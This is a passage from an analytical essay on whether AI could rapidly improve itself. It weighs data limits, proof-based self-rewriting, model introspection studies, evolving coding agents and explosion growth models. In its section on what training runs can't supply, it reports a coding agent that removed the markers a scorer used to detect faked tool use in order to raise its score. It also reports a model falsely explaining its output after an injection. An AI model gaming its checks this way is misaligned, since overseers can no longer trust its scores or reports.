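The essay's other objection is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution has given us thousands of types of neuron and many specialised brain regions, whereas a transformer consists of a few kinds of part repeated many times. But the genome can hold only about 750 megabytes (about three billion letters at two bits each), while the weights of Llama 3 8B take up about 16 gigabytes. So the genome can't contain anything like a library of facts, though it could contain a very good way of learning them.

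A short description can still take enormous work to find. The human brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection acting on living animals. It shows that a learner can learn from far less language than today's models use, but not how hard such a learner would be to discover, or whether a closed system could recognise one without testing it on new data.

People and language models also learn different things. A teenager learns to be one person, usually with one or two languages, while a language model learns to continue text by millions of authors about law, medicine, programming and almost everything else. Language models need far more text partly because they have so much to learn, and a fair comparison would have to account for that.

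How quickly people learn a new subject depends partly on years of earlier learning, and the same can be true of models. Yang reports that training on 1,000 worked examples turned an existing language model into a competitive reasoning model. He argues that 1,000 questions couldn't have taught it the mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

### Can a model surpass the people who wrote its training text?

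More efficient learning might still leave a model no more capable than the people whose writing it learned from. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that a language model trained on human text learns to simulate its writers. A very large model might portray an average person better than any novelist could, but the person it portrays would still have average abilities.

The essay allows for some improvement. Groups of people write encyclopedias and scientific papers slowly, with many corrections, and a model could learn to write at that standard in one attempt. It might also extrapolate from average people and geniuses to someone slightly smarter than anyone who has ever lived. The essay puts the limit at an IQ of perhaps 240, with the caveat that such numbers may not mean much. To go further, these simulated geniuses would have to write a new internet's worth of text for the next model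 to learn from.

The essay assumes that a model 2.4 times as capable needs 2.4 times as much text, and that each word takes 2.4 times as much computing to write. Producing the new text would therefore take nearly six times as much computing as producing the first internet by simulation. The essay acknowledges that these proportions are guesses, and the calculation assumes that learning never becomes more efficient. A data multiplier of five would more than cover the extra text needed for one such step, but it couldn't do so again at every later step.

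In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky had already argued against the idea of a human ceiling. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, as in Sutskever's example of the mystery novel. Someone can write "8051, 83, 97" after multiplying 83 by 97, but a model that has to predict the second number from the first must find a factor of 8051. If the primes have hundreds of digits, multiplying them is still easy, but no one knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing how the experiment turned out, while a model has to predict the results.

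So the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but training won't necessarily produce a superhuman model. Lists of factored numbers make up very little of the internet, so a model that can't factor numbers loses almost nothing on its average score. Some results also depend on facts that the rest of the text doesn't determine, so no amount of skill would let a model predict those results.

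Another difficulty is getting the model to use what it knows. An ideal predictor that sees the opening moves of a weak chess player will predict weak moves, even if it could find better ones. Simply asking it to continue the game won't reveal its full ability.

Sometimes a very simple change to how a model chooses its output is enough. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at about 1,500. Choosing this way is in effect a vote among the players. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than the one a typical player would choose.

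This refutes the strongest version of the claim, that a model can at best match the people it learned from. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the players share. When Zhang's team trained the network on games by players rated up to 1,500, it did not surpass them, apparently because their play was less varied.

The essay's postscript makes an exception for mathematics and perhaps programming, where answers are easy to check. It suggests that AI might become vastly superhuman at mathematics long before it reaches a comparable level in fields where checking a result takes years.

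## Can a system improve by examining and redesigning itself?

In the experiments on fixed text, much of the gain came from better ways of learning that people found, such as stronger weight decay. An AI that can edit its own code, training method or architecture might find more. It would need a way to tell which edits help. It could look for a proof that an edit helps, examine its own workings, or try each edit and measure the result.

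### Waiting for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. A Gödel machine starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a goal, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

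expected reward after switching to the rewrite now > expected reward after keeping the current program.

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

This rule accounts for later rewrites, because a machine that keeps its current program also keeps searching. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of any better rewrite it might find. A proof shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. But if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is the best one.

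Some of these proofs would be short. If a new version of a subroutine gives the same results in half the time, and installing it takes a moment, the machine can prove that switching to it is better than keeping the old one without calculating the exact value of either choice.

Most useful changes to a language model can't be proved useful in advance. Whether stronger weight decay will help a model predict unseen text depends on the text and on billions of weights, and nobody has axioms from which the answer follows. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it edit files and run commands. Even giving the agent more tools may not help, because a testing tool built for one setup can confuse it in another.

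Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds a limit that no amount of computing removes. Some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms. If one of them is that a particular change would be an improvement, the machine can't make that change.

Long before that, the search becomes impractical. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every proof-writing program and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. With 16 possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁶ of the time. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second could then need 40 billion years for each step of the right program. A trained network could guide the search, as in AlphaProof, but the search would still need axioms strong enough to settle the question.

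### A threshold for introspection

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a preprint from July 2026, takes its main idea from John von Neumann. In the 1940s he noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are. He argued that machines above some critical size could also make things as complex as themselves, and he designed a self-copying machine that carried its own blueprint. The preprint's conjecture is that self-improvement has a similar threshold, below which it stalls or reverses, and that a system must be able to simulate its own operation to cross it.

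Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can produce its own full text without containing a complete copy of it. For any procedure f that always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns any program into one that prints the original program's text, then e prints its own text.

A program can write out its own complete text by storing a piece of text once and using it twice, as an instruction and as the material the instruction acts on. The same method works in English: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it in full, including the quoted part.

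The preprint applies the theorem to a more elaborate f, which simulates a program for at most T steps, scores the result, and outputs an edited version of the program. The theorem then guarantees that there is a program that simulates, scores and edits itself. Without the limit of T steps, the simulation might run forever.

A program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program. In the proof, it does this by accepting every change and counting through all possible texts until it reaches the right one. For a text of 1,000 bits, that could take about 10³⁰⁰ changes. The result establishes that the program can change any part of its code, but it gives no reason to think that the program would find improvements in a reasonable time.

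The preprint also proves that improvement is undecidable in general. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program plays chess well. For any program Q, we could build a new program that runs Q and then plays like AlphaZero. The new program would play well if and only if Q eventually stops. The checker could then determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

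The theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but a self-improving system only has to judge the changes it is considering, and it can do that by running a new version for an hour and counting the wins. The preprint avoids the problem in the same way, by limiting simulations to T steps. The theorem also applies only to what a program outputs, so it doesn't cover changes that make a program faster without changing its answers.

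The case for the threshold itself is weaker. The preprint proves that a system needs an internal description of itself to make every possible edit to its own code without getting any of that code from outside. Improvement requires much less. An AI in a data centre could read its code and weights from a disk, change one part, and run a copy to see what happens. The preprint counts this as outside help, but the disk contains no new information about the world, and the system could just as well be defined to include it.

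The preprint describes what current language models do as "quasi-introspection". They have some information about their own abilities, but they predict their own behaviour poorly, find their own errors unreliably, and make only shallow changes to themselves. A model can't normally read its weights while it runs, and they wouldn't fit in its prompt. A small model with eight billion weights has 8,000 times as many weights as a million-token prompt has tokens.

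### How well do models report their own states?

While a model processes text, it calculates large sets of temporary numbers called *activations*. A model that could describe its activations accurately might be able to diagnose its own mistakes. But a plausible description is weak evidence of an accurate one, because models are trained on many people's descriptions of their thoughts and could be imitating them.

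Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the activations himself. To find a pattern for capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on similar text without capitals. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a pattern related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

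Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the injection strength and place in the network that worked best. They did better than the other models Lindsey tested, but he stresses that failures "remain the norm".

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, though the injection also led it to give a false account of what had happened.

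Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the injection test measures introspection, because a model might pass by noticing only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructions explained the difference. The researchers had no access to the Claude models Lindsey used, which may do better.

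They also re-examined an experiment in which a model had to predict a measure of its own internal conflict. The prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for instance by stating that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict which of three groups its activations fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time on one version. A simple classifier given only words such as "France" and "Rome", without the model's later processing, was right 50% of the time. Success at this task is therefore not evidence that a model has examined its own internal state.

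Other tests have given conflicting results, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two of them. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

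*Don't Ask* (2026) reports that asking a model to rate an internal state numerically changes that state, so the rating is a poor measure of the state before the question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to introspection, with evidence that models process information about their internal states before they answer and regulate whether to express it.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) is the clearest recent negative result. The researchers gave a model an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

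An instrument could read information in the model that the model didn't report, so this result is less discouraging than it seems for a system trying to redesign itself. An AI with access to its own activations could train and use such an instrument, much as people take their temperature instead of guessing it. Poor introspection is a bigger handicap for a model that has to rely on self-reports.

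### Systems that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to itself instead of requiring proof that they help. Zhang and colleagues started it with one simple coding agent, and it keeps that agent and its working descendants in an archive. Each iteration goes as follows.

1. *Select.* The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few working offspring.
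2. *Diagnose.* A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. *Rewrite.* The parent adds the improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. *Test.* The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

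where a is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth gets 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine offspring, its weight is down to 0.05, and the program picks the two about equally often. Keeping weaker agents in play turned out to matter. The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored lower than their own parents.

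The first agent solved 20.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, which uses real faults in published software. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The changes were the kind a software engineer might make. The new code let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. The new code also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it hadn't evolved with. On that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

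To test whether the improvement was recursive, Zhang's team ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its gains tapered off early, which suggests that better agents were also better at making the next improvement. But that version cost about $10,000 a run, less than half as much as the full system, so extra computing may explain some of the difference.

Outside tests determine every score, so none of this is introspection in the strict sense. The diagnosing model even receives the tests that a failed solution had to pass. Zhang and colleagues looked for solutions copied from these tests and found none.

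People also designed the loop, and the machine can't change how it chooses parents or maintains the archive. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that fixed procedures like these will eventually hold agents back, because a procedure that suits a weak agent may not suit a strong one or a new subject. One of its examples is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager chooses its own tasks, and it outperformed a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But it learns every skill by the same method, which its designers chose.

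Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, guides its search by how well an agent's whole lineage performs. For example, an agent that solves 30% of tasks but has descendants that solve 55% may be a better parent than one that solves 40% but whose descendants never exceed 45%. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Gödel Agent and a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This ability doesn't guarantee better edits, and the Gödel Agent still doesn't change its language model's weights.

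The survey of 1,250 papers found a similar pattern. Companies already use loops that refine a system for a while and then level off. But model collapse, the cost of computing and the need for outside checks still limit open-ended recursive self-improvement. Even a loop that runs without human review can depend on a test that people wrote.

### Training runs as experiments

Sceptics object that a system gains no knowledge by rewriting itself, since a closed program's description length grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps it runs. The main reply is that a better learning algorithm extracts more from the same data, and that a system can test whether an algorithm is better by running it. For example, an AI could train one small model with its current method and another with a new one, then compare their losses on text that neither was trained on. Neither model can alter that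 text, so the comparison is an outside check, even though the AI can run it entirely within the data centre.

Even the Gödel machine learns some things by running a program and checking the result. Schmidhuber gave it an instruction that reads part of its memory and adds the contents to a proof as an established fact, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output.

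Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, shows what a system can find by running programs. Gemini models propose changes to code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for such matrices since 1969. The rules of algebra had always implied that this was possible, so the discovery is a clear example of latent structure.

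AlphaEvolve also made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster. The speedup depended on measurements of particular chips. It cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so a Gemini model helped speed up the training of its successors. If every round saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a narrower task, in which its Claude models try to speed up code that trains a small AI model. According to *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), they made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. At that speed, a run that used to take an hour takes about 70 seconds, so an AI with the same chips could try far more ideas.

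Anthropic produced these figures itself, on a task it chose. They compare successive Claude models, so they don't show one system improving itself without new data. Any large speed-up also depends partly on how slow the starting code was, and the same waste can't be removed twice. Faster training also doesn't mean that a model learns more from each document. To show that it does, Anthropic would have to compare losses after training on the same text.

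An AI that tests many changes to itself can mistake luck for improvement. If it tries 100 changes to its training method, none of which has any effect, and the measured loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the 100 will look better by about 0.025 through luck alone. This kind of error probably affected the Darwin Gödel Machine's results on the Polyglot benchmark. Its best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to evaluate agents during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

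The remedy is to repeat the test with new random numbers and new held-back text. But a closed system has a limited amount of text to hold back, and the more often it chooses methods by their scores on the same passages, the less reliable those scores become. With a large archive, this may not be a serious problem for a long time.

### What the runs can't supply

A system can use a training run to find out which of two methods gets the lower loss, but not whether a lower loss is worth having. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of stopping its agents from pretending to have used tools. One agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect the pretence, which raised its score and so counted as an improvement.

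A system could also try to improve the measure. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* mentions the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluators along with its agents. But then something has to decide which evaluator is better. The survey of 1,250 papers separates this problem into checking whether a research direction has succeeded and choosing which directions are worth checking, and a stronger checker helps only with the first. Stored human writing contains a great deal about what people want, so a closed system wouldn't have to start from nothing, but it couldn't ask anyone whether it had understood them correctly.

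Training runs also can't supply missing facts about the world. An AI could hold back all medical papers published after 2020 and look for the training method that best predicts them from earlier papers. That method might well learn faster from the next decade's papers too, but somebody would still have to run the trials those papers report.

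## How fast could recursive self-improvement go on each view?

If an AI sometimes has to wait for a trial to finish or a chip to heat up, the speed of recursive self-improvement depends on how often it waits and for how long. A simple growth model can be used to turn each side's arguments about data into claims about how long self-improvement would take.

### A growth model with waiting

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Software here means training methods, synthetic data and anything else besides chips that determines how much research the AI gets done in a month. Let r be the number of times the software doubles whenever total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

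2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is because software doubles when total effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But the AI now works twice as fast, which halves the time.

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and the software doubles at a steady rate. If r is less than 1, progress slows down. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the whole series ends within about 21 months. Real software would reach some limit first, but people still call this kind of accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips a *software intelligence explosion*.

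These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true value of r. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 1.2, the same series would take 55 months. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last.

Now suppose something slows each doubling. The table shows how long a large improvement takes when r = 2 and the first doubling would take six months without the slowdown.

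| Delay | Months to improve 1,000-fold | Months to improve a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| One month of waiting per doubling | 29.8 | 40.5 |
| One year of waiting per doubling | 139.8 | 260.5 |

The thousandfold improvement comes ten months later whether every doubling takes 50% longer or takes an extra month. After that, the 50% delay keeps shrinking as the AI speeds up, so progress still explodes, but a fixed extra month slows progress to a steady rate of nearly one doubling a month.

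Doubling once a month would still improve AI about 4,000-fold a year, so a month's wait per doubling would be little comfort to anyone worried about the speed of AI progress. A year's wait would slow progress greatly, but it would also make it slower than it has been with human researchers. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. For waits to average a year, outside data would have to become harder to get than it has been so far.

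*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the same point more generally. Growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time for one cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if the nth doubling took 12/n months, the first ten doublings would take 35 months and the next ninety only 27 more, but infinitely many doublings would still take infinite time.

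The waiting model assumes that research stops while the AI waits for data. But the AI could work on something else, or request data several steps before needing it. Requesting data early would shorten the delay if the AI could predict what it would need.

### Forethought's case for a fast explosion

Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks divides future progress into three periods. First, companies scale up their models until AI matches people at AI research. Then a software intelligence explosion happens inside a data centre. Finally, AI learns to do most other jobs. The essay grants that a data shortage might significantly delay the start of all this, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little data showing how good researchers decide what to try. It doesn't estimate how long the delay would be.

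Once the explosion begins, the quantity of data could limit its speed. AI companies have trained each generation of models on far more data than the last, which can't continue on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought expects no delay from this, because better software by definition gets the same ability from less computing and less data. Researchers also don't need new data for every experiment, because they can test many methods on the same text.

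Data *quality* is a more serious problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models for its AI to learn from. This works because some people already have the skill. Once AI is better than the best human expert, it has to produce better examples than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because it will often still be easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

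The essay calls another obstacle the *paradigm tax*. Today's models learned how transformers work from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. If an AI invents a replacement for the transformer, nobody will have written anything about it. The AI could add its own description to the next model's training data, but current models learn poorly from a handful of documents. An AI that matched human researchers on existing methods could therefore fall behind them on methods it had invented. It could write a large and varied set of examples to train on, or improve how models learn from a few documents, but either would take time and compute.

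Forethought guesses that these problems might make every step take 50% longer, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion. If an AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 month to get from there to superintelligence, steps that are 50% longer would take 6 months and 1.5 months. Progress would still accelerate.

This example assumes that the delay is proportional to the work. With a fixed two-month wait, the first step would still take six months, but the next would take three. A later step that needed only a week of research would take about eleven days with the proportional delay and more than two months with the fixed wait.

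A proportional delay seems reasonable for the paradigm tax, since an AI that works faster also writes its training examples faster. It is less reasonable for anything that depends on people or physical processes. Forethought replies that the explosion requires little that depends on them, because the task the AI has to master is AI research, which the company can watch it do every day.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter version raises a harder problem in a comment. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and they have to keep updating it as the field changes. An AI that needs a vast number of examples to learn might not keep up with a field it was itself changing quickly. In that case, AI would have to become able to learn from few examples before the explosion, not as a result of it. Forethought expects AI's advantages in speed, numbers and knowledge to make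 up for this weakness at first, but nobody has tested this.

### From the data centre to other jobs

The explosion would produce an AI that was very good at AI research but hadn't learned most other jobs. Forethought expects it to have developed a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. Developers could design such a method on mathematics and programming, then test whether it also worked for learning to play World of Warcraft and to use specialised accounting software and an awkward government computer system. A method that passed would probably work on other unfamiliar jobs too.

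The AI would then need examples of those jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Forethought thinks the larger difficulty is that companies may refuse to share such data, because their staff's knowledge often keeps competitors out.

Paying companies well for their data might not be enough to get them all to sell. In one of the essay's examples, three companies supply the parts of a sandwich and earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9. If only two sold, profits would rise to $5, but the third company could demand $4 of that because nobody else had its data. The two sellers would then share $1, half of what they earned before. If all three sold and split the $9 equally, each would get $3, so each would be tempted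 to hold out for the $4.

A company could instead let the AI learn from its data only if the resulting model worked solely for that company. The AI would then learn more slowly, because it couldn't combine what it learned at different firms. Forethought still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because firms that refused to use it would lose business to firms that used it.

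### Practice that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doesn't expect superintelligence in other fields to follow quickly. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI that improved itself against tests in a data centre would get excellent scores without getting much better at real work.

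Most writing about a job describes it or gives advice about it, and doesn't record how anyone did it. Reed's example is the card game Dominion. Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the game but doesn't play it very well. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. That may be why AI has learned programming so much faster than other jobs. Reed compares training on most other subjects to training AlphaZero on chess commentary with no games.

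Learning more from each example, or better sample efficiency, wouldn't solve this problem, because even a learner a thousand times more efficient than today's would learn nothing from zero examples.

Reed also doubts that an AI could simulate the missing practice. It would need to know whether the simulation was accurate, which is difficult even in programming. He reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. For some tasks, the information doesn't exist anywhere yet. For example, nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product they haven't been offered, and the customers may not know either.

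Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but his plans are useless about five minutes into the game. Human players also adapt during the game, though, and Forethought's view depends on an AI that can adapt quickly, not one that has predicted everything in advance. Reed replies that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which of two methods adapts better without a varied set of real problems to try them on.

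That answer probably underestimates how varied digital problems can be. An AI company also has plenty of real problems in its own research, software and computer systems. Reed's argument is therefore weaker against the possibility that an AI could become very good at AI research inside a data centre than against the possibility that it could learn to run a large company there. Reed and Forethought both think someone has to collect real-world data before an AI can run a large company, but they disagree about how long that takes.

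In an example Reed gave Transformer, every employee at TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, wears a camera and explains what they are doing. He suspects that gathering enough recordings to begin would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. If an AI needed five attempts and each took six months, the process would take two and a half years, however fast the AI could think between attempts.

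Transformer also describes a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments in which models learn to resist hidden malicious instructions. The work needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the supply of such people is limited. McIntyre warns that companies that try to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

### Learning on the job

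Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is pessimistic about the next few years and very optimistic about the decades after them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that AI companies spend heavily on teaching models to use particular tools, such as web browsers and Excel. He argues that this spending would be a waste if the companies expected to have an AI soon that could learn on the job as people do. One reply is that they need these skills to build an automated AI researcher, but Patel notes that such a researcher wouldn't have to be good at PowerPoint.

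But a company that expected to automate research in two years would still want to sell useful products until then, so this is weak evidence about what the companies believe. Patel's argument about the nature of work is more convincing. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and a typical job includes hundreds of small tasks like this one. Training a separate model for each task would cost more than employing a person who can learn them from a few comments.

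Patel therefore expects the main gains to come from *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning as it works. Copies of an AI would do different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned. He calls the result a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, as opposed to one inside a data centre. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also expected diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their clients and the next thousand much less.

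Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a much shorter forecast. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the problem may be easier than it seems. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as something yet to arrive.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by Patel from June 2026, argues that making today's models bigger won't make them learn as efficiently as people. It uses a scaling law published by DeepMind in 2022, which gives a model's loss as

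loss = constant + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. When a company divides its computing between the two in the best way, the term for weights is about 0.82 times as large as the term for data. An infinitely large model would make the term for weights zero, so the term for data could grow by a factor of 1.82 without changing the loss. Because the exponent on D is only 0.28, this allows the company to use about 8.5 times less data (Patel rounds this to ten). By his estimate, frontier models train on nearly a million times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood.

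The calculation applies to one way of training. The experiments with weight decay and ensembles described earlier got several times more from the same text by changing the method. The calculation does show that a model that learns as efficiently as a person would need a very different method, and Forethought agrees. Patel leaves open whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could discover one.

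His view of competition has changed. In December he expected rivals to copy any advance in continual learning quickly, so that no company would get far ahead. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, predicts that the leader's advantage will grow, because the best model will get the most users and learn the most from them. It also predicts that companies will feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from their users, Mythos would have missed four months of learning from the public.

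### Friction and bottlenecks

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive. He accepts that AI already helps build better AI, but thinks each additional agent or chip will contribute less than the last. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. In the final stages of training, he says, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

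He also doubts that a company could make good use of thousands of AI researchers at once. One person can direct three or four agents, and a few people can direct thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

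1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If AI makes 90% of the work a thousand times faster, the whole job becomes only about ten times faster, because the other 10% now takes up nearly all the time.

The formula assumes that the slow share stays slow. If people limit progress because they can't think of enough tasks, the limit disappears once AI can choose tasks as well as they can. Lambert thinks the AI systems would soon have the same trouble, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. He also points out that an AI company's leaders will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing, though he considers this a smaller source of friction.

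François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a broader version of the argument in 2017, in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and a set of tools, so improving a brain alone achieves little. He also argued that whenever one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Science has more people and better tools every decade, he wrote, but its progress has been roughly linear.

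Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He agrees that any learner needs some experience, but argues that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. If an AI given an octopus's body needed three days to learn to use it, Chollet would be right that it needed practice, but this would hardly slow it down. Yudkowsky also points to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days. That example is weaker evidence for subjects where results can't be checked perfectly, as earlier sections showed.

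Yudkowsky answers Chollet's claim that self-improving systems grow linearly in practice by pointing out that the world economy has grown exponentially. This refutes the claim as stated, but exponential growth corresponds to r = 1 in the model above, not to an explosion. World output grew by around 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by around 3% a year in recent decades. So the economy has kept growing despite its bottlenecks, but its growth has not sped up.

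In an early forum exchange on this question, one commenter argued that there will always be a bottleneck outside the part being improved, because knowledge ultimately comes from the real world. Another replied that an AI could surpass people long before reaching that limit, since people don't observe the world as fast as they could or draw every conclusion from what they see. The first answered that the limit already applies, because anyone who could get better results with less data and more computing would already be doing so.

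This describes a research laboratory well at a particular moment, because the laboratory will already have chosen the best mixture of thinking and experiments its budget allows. But the best mixture depends on what each one costs. If thinking becomes a thousand times cheaper and experiments don't, the best mixture will include much more thinking about each experiment. The argument therefore doesn't show that the limit moves slowly, since the cost of thinking would fall very fast in a software intelligence explosion.

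### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and by definition the number of chips hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion. Forethought considers this a greater obstacle to an explosion than a lack of data. Some new methods also help much more when a company trains a larger model. If progress were only half as fast once training runs stopped growing, r would be half as large as past progress suggests. Lowering r from 2 to 1 would turn an explosion into steady doubling, and lowering it from 1.2 to 0.6 would make each doubling take about 1.6 times as long as the last.

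Some evidence suggests that this matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. A laboratory limited to small models would have gained much less from the same ideas.

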